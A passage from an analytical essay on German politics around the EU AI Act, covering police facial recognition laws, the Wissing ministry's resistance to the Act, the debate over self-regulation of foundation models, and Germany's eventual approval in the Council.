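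Faeser's ministry stressed that the plan did not include live recognition in public spaces. Read literally, the plan also left the 2022 red line intact, since a website is not ordinarily a public space. That reading is not very satisfying, as D64's reply shows, because many photos online were taken in streets and squares. Zimmermann could have defended or attacked the draft without contradicting what he had signed. No statement by him about the draft was found, so his position on it is unknown.

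An Islamist killed three people at a festival in Solingen on 23 August, and the government quickly adopted a "security package" that included the face searches (heise online's *Harsh criticism for "all-round biometric surveillance"*). The SPD, Green and FDP groups themselves introduced the bill on fighting terrorism in the Bundestag (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*). There was unrest among Social Democrats and Greens, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort: Matthias Miersch*. In October the three groups agreed on some limits, with Dirk Wiese negotiating for the SPD (heise online's *Traffic lights for biometric monitoring and big data analysis*). The Bundestag passed the package, but the Bundesrat blocked the part with the face searches.

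The plan outlasted the coalition, and in March 2025 negotiators from the CDU/CSU and SPD wrote face searches on the internet into a draft of their own coalition agreement. Live recognition at stations and airports was still in square brackets, which usually means that the two sides have not agreed (Arbeitsgruppe 1 von Union und SPD (2025)). That summer Hesse introduced live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station under its own police law. Vogtschmidt and colleagues call this the first regular use in Germany and the breaking of a dam. They also noted in March 2026 that the government's bill to implement the AI Act did not restrict biometric identification.

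The new Federal Police Act, by contrast, provides for live facial recognition, which was not in the government's original bill. The CDU/CSU and SPD groups added it by amendment in July 2026. In the interior committee, both groups voted in favour, and the Greens and the Left voted against. The Bundestag passed the bill with the coalition's votes (taz, *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung*, 2026), but a mishap in the vote made a second one necessary. On 25 September the bill received the absolute majority it needed, and the Bundesrat consented (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026). In *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, a comment for netzpolitik.org, Schwarzbeck (2026) argued that such automated surveillance has no place in a democracy.

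The SPD can fairly point out that the German law is stricter than the AI Act requires. It leaves out the exception for suspects and provides for a scientific evaluation, starting two years after the first system goes into use. But in 2023 the group had regretted that there was no full ban, and the Federal Police would have remained fully banned from using such systems if the Bundestag had passed no law on the subject. It is hard to see how passing one fits the promise of February 2024. The change of coalition partner partly explains it, since the CDU/CSU had long been keener on such powers, but the law could not have passed without the SPD's votes.

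Plans to let police search the internet for faces have also returned. In April 2026, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt (CSU) and justice minister Stefanie Hubig (SPD) agreed in cabinet on three bills giving the police new digital powers, according to junge Welt. The ministries' drafts would let investigators compare faces and voices with material on the internet to find both suspects and witnesses. They would also let the migration office check asylum seekers who lack valid passports.

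In *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that these searches would break the AI Act. Software cannot search the whole internet for a face each time someone asks, so it has to collect and process the pictures beforehand and store them in a database. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the Bundestag's research service largely agreed that a database is needed, but saw some lawful ways to build one, for instance within a targeted investigation. The drafts would also let the police send the pictures to private providers outside the EU. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann object that a state may not buy a service that it could not lawfully run itself.

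## Germany's approval in the Council and the dispute with the digital ministry

The SPD led the government that approved the AI Act for Germany in February 2024, but it held none of the ministries that argued over the vote. The economics and justice ministries shared the lead in representing Germany in the negotiations, according to the economics ministry's announcement of the approval (BMWK, 2024). Robert Habeck of the Greens ran the economics ministry, and Marco Buschmann of the FDP ran the justice ministry. The objections came from the ministry for digital affairs and transport under Volker Wissing, also of the FDP.

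Wissing's role was disputed even in Berlin. In a motion that the digital committee rejected in November 2023, the CDU/CSU counted his ministry among the leads, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). A month later the Christian Democrat Reinhard Brandl told Wissing in the same committee that the digital ministry had played no role. Brandl added that he liked Wissing's position but couldn't see that it had influenced the talks. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Wissing replied that he had represented Germany on AI in the G7 and G20, and that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers had been his idea.

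One FDP minister helped negotiate the Act and another held up its approval, so the dispute was not simply between the SPD and the FDP.

Germany casts a single vote in the Council, and its ministries have to agree on it beforehand. If they can't, Germany normally abstains, which has happened so often that diplomats in Brussels call it a "German vote". An abstention on the AI Act would have had the same effect as a vote against it, because the Act needed the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 percent of the population could block it. Germany has nearly 19 percent and France about 15, so they could have blocked the Act with two more countries the size of Slovakia. Without Germany, France and Italy had only about 28 percent.

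### The proposal to let developers regulate themselves

Most of the argument concerned foundation models, as people then called general-purpose AI models. In November 2023, members of the European Parliament walked out of a meeting with the member states over these models, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The same month, the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

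The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, limits, size and results in tests for bias and security. The contents would follow best practice among developers. A supervisory body could write guidelines and check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties later, after a further study. The three governments also rejected a two-tier system with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

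They argued that if only the big providers, most of them American, had to follow the rules, smaller European ones would seem to gain an advantage but might lose their customers' trust, Euronews reported. This is a fair argument for treating all providers equally, but it would support equally strict rules just as well. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, attributed the proposal to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, a German and a French company that develop such models.

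Wissing himself argued from principle, telling Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology." In December he told the digital committee that nobody could foresee the effects of rules on the technology itself. AI might change so fast, he said, that the rules no longer fitted, and developers would then leave Europe.

Wissing had a point, since the same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the ranking is likely to do much harm if it goes wrong. But a small firm that builds ranking software on another company's model must meet the high-risk requirements without knowing how that model was trained. Franziska Brantner, the state secretary in the economics ministry, made this point to the committee when she defended transparency duties for developers. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that the European Parliament found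 it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the whole burden to smaller companies. Wissing's principle is a good reason to keep the rules on models light, but a weak reason to have none. The three governments did not fully follow it, since a compulsory model card is a rule about the technology.

The proposal was not Wissing's alone. Brantner traced it to a meeting of the three countries' economics ministers in Rome, and Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry said it belonged to the whole German government. If so, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, shared responsibility for it. On 15 November, a few days before the proposal became public, Anna Christmann of the economics ministry told the committee that the government had a very clear position and wanted to separate the development of models from their use and ask developers mainly for transparency. According to the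 Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Marvi spoke next for the SPD and asked about the recent AI summit in Britain.

### The rules for general-purpose AI models

In December the negotiators gave up pure self-regulation and chose the two tiers that the three governments had opposed.

| | Three-country proposal, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for models in general | Model card | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of the training content |
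| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, reports on serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Role of codes | Main instrument | A way to show compliance until technical standards exist |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began |

The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. Brantner told the committee in December 2023 that, from what the ministry had heard, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above this threshold.

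Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to risk. Marvi pointed out that the trend was towards smaller models and that the rules could also have sorted models by how much people use them. He asked what position the government had taken on this. Brantner replied that user numbers could count as well and that the EU could adjust the criteria over time. The final Act lets the Commission consider user numbers and place a model in the upper tier even if it is below the computing threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new trilogue.

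Marvi also asked how Brantner judged the result, given that the government had at first wanted to keep foundation models out of the Act. Brantner replied that the government had never wanted that. She said it had wanted codes of practice for the smaller models and had got them. Her account is only partly right. The three governments did ask for something compulsory, and codes play a large part in the final rules. But their proposal applied self-regulation to large and small models alike, so her description fits the final rules better than Germany's original request. Meyer-Cabri made the more modest claim that the initiative had left one area less regulated than Parliament had originally intended.

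In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release of 10 December, Marvi and Zorn welcomed the end of self-regulation and the stricter rules for models with systemic risk, which they expected to protect fundamental rights and build trust. They were also glad that the Act did not treat all generative AI as high-risk. They did not mention that a government led by their own party had proposed self-regulation.

### From reservations to approval

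Wissing came to the digital committee on 13 December, after the other two ministries had finished presenting the deal. He said he could not give a final judgement without a written text, but was not trying to reject the compromise. He also said Europe should not become the most tightly regulated market, and that he would follow the matter constructively but not uncritically.

The SPD could have pressed Wissing on this, but its speaker, Johannes Schätzl, spent the group's time on fibre networks and mobile phone masts. Marvi and Zorn had already left, and Zimmermann asked Wissing no questions.

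The doubts grew in January. On the 12th, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), a report by a German news service, described the German vote as unclear and said that the FDP's members of the European Parliament rejected the deal. According to Mangin, in *Artificial intelligence*, France and Germany wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their own companies. Belgium, which now chaired the Council, presented the final text on 24 January and told the member states that they could only accept or reject it. Bertuzzi reported that France was privately looking for enough allies to win concessions or even reject the deal.

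By 29 January the Chancellery had stepped in. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, the FDP and especially Wissing's ministry resisted it, and other countries were waiting to see what Germany would do. Wissing gave way the next day, saying the wrangling had ended with "an acceptable compromise", and the economics and justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes.

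That left France without its most important ally. Italy chaired the G7 that year and wanted to avoid a row. The French government was also divided, since its interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police and its culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders. France finally agreed "with strict conditions", and on 2 February the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, wrote that this had been far from certain. The ministers' formal vote on 21 May was also unanimous, according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

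### What Wissing got in return

Wissing said on 30 January that he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized firms that would spare them disproportionate requirements. He gave no details (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024, *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*).

He can hardly have meant changes made to the Act's articles in January. Bertuzzi reported that the negotiators had already locked them and that Belgium resisted any significant change. Governments tried to influence the preamble, so Wissing may have obtained a sentence or two there. He may also have meant earlier successes. The main help for small firms that the economics ministry listed on 2 February was the regulatory sandboxes, which Brantner had already told the committee about in December.

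Germany could also have put its reservations on record, as it did in December 2022. According to a government answer published by the Bundestag (2023), it approved the Council's negotiating position that month but added a statement on what still needed improvement. Bertuzzi mentions statements by Austria and Slovakia in February 2024 but none by Germany.

Wissing most likely got a promise about how Germany would apply the Act. "We will use the maximum scope to avoid double regulation," he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). Three days later, Habeck and his ministry also promised rules without red tape, though they may have wanted that anyway. Table.Media's report on the agreement, *AI Act* (2024), concluded that Wissing had been unable to get his way, which seems right as far as the text of the Act is concerned.

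In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release of 2 February, Marvi and Zorn wanted to use the same scope for stricter national rules instead. The coalition had agreed on how to vote but put off deciding what to do with the law afterwards. When the Bundestag passed the German implementing law in June 2026, under a different coalition, the internet industry association eco (2026) praised it for carrying out the EU's requirements one to one. That is closer to what Wissing had wanted than to what Marvi and Zorn had planned.

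### Would it have been "fatal" to drop the Act?

Marvi and Zorn began their statement of 2 February with relief that the government was now united behind the Act. They were alluding to the dispute, but did not name Wissing or the FDP. They argued that the Act should pass despite its compromises because people needed protection against discrimination, broad surveillance and manipulation. They said it would be "fatal" to drop the good results of years of negotiation.

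The timing helped them. Meyer-Cabri had told the digital committee in December 2023 that the outgoing European Parliament would hold its last session around early April. If the Act had not passed by then, it would have had to wait for the Parliament elected in June and probably for a new Commission, which took office only in December 2024.

The KI Bundesverband, an industry association, made the same case even though it was critical of the Act. In a statement of 26 January, it noted the German hesitation "with some astonishment" and warned that a failure might do more damage than the Act itself (KI Bundesverband, 2024). It said that companies outside the technology sector could face months of uncertainty over whether and how to introduce AI products, and asked whether a political signal was worth that. Its view carries more weight than the SPD group's own, because its members would have to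 pay for complying with the Act. But it argued cautiously, from the harm a failure could cause, and also said that politicians would have to clarify and adjust the Act quickly if it passed.

Wissing had taken the opposite view before the trilogue. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD reminded the committee that he had said a failure would be less dramatic and that the important thing was to get the law right. Brantner agreed with him that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad result, although she thought this result was fairly good.

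Later events give Wissing's view some support. The EU had to revise the Act less than two years after it entered into force, and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems before they applied. When negotiators agreed on the revision in May 2026, Bitkom (2026) welcomed it partly because it avoided duplicate testing and paperwork for industrial AI. This duplication sounds much like the double regulation Wissing had wanted to prevent. With another year or two of negotiations, the EU might have got these points right the first time.

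A second attempt at the law probably would not have solved the biggest problem, which was the delay in technical standards and national preparations. Neither the standards bodies nor the governments had much reason to hurry before there was a law. The election of June 2024 also moved the European Parliament to the right, so new negotiations could easily have ended with weaker protection for fundamental rights. The bans that have applied since February 2025 would have come later or not at all. The EU was also able to repair some of the law's faults in the revision, which is an argument for passing an imperfect law.

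"Fatal" was too strong a word, because the Commission could have tried again and data protection law would have stayed in force in the meantime. But a failure would have done serious damage, and voting yes was probably the better choice for a party that wanted more protection.

The gain in certainty was smaller than the SPD group had hoped. Bitkom (2024) said on the day of the German agreement that certainty would depend above all on how the EU and Germany interpreted and applied the rules. On the day of the Council's final vote, KI Bundesverband, the association of AI companies, wrote in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) that its members now largely knew which rules to expect, but that questions such as who would supervise them in Germany were still open.

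### Zimmermann's silence and Wissing's later view

No comment by Zimmermann on Wissing's stance has turned up for the months between the three-country proposal and the Council's final vote. He had earlier tried to influence the German position, and the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion release he signed in April 2022 consisted largely of requests to the federal government. But in January 2024 the Chancellery was trying to persuade Wissing, and a spokesman for the chancellor's party had good reason not to attack a coalition partner's minister in public. Zimmermann may well have said more in private. His silence is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of Wissing or of the proposal to let developers regulate themselves.

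After the Act had entered into force, Wissing told the news agency dpa that some of its provisions went too far and that he would have preferred rules friendlier to innovation, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*. He said start-ups wanted to develop technology, not spend their money on lawyers. Yet he no longer thought that a failure would have been less dramatic. "But in the end, a compromise is better than no regulation at all," he said. Marvi and Zorn had argued roughly the same in February.
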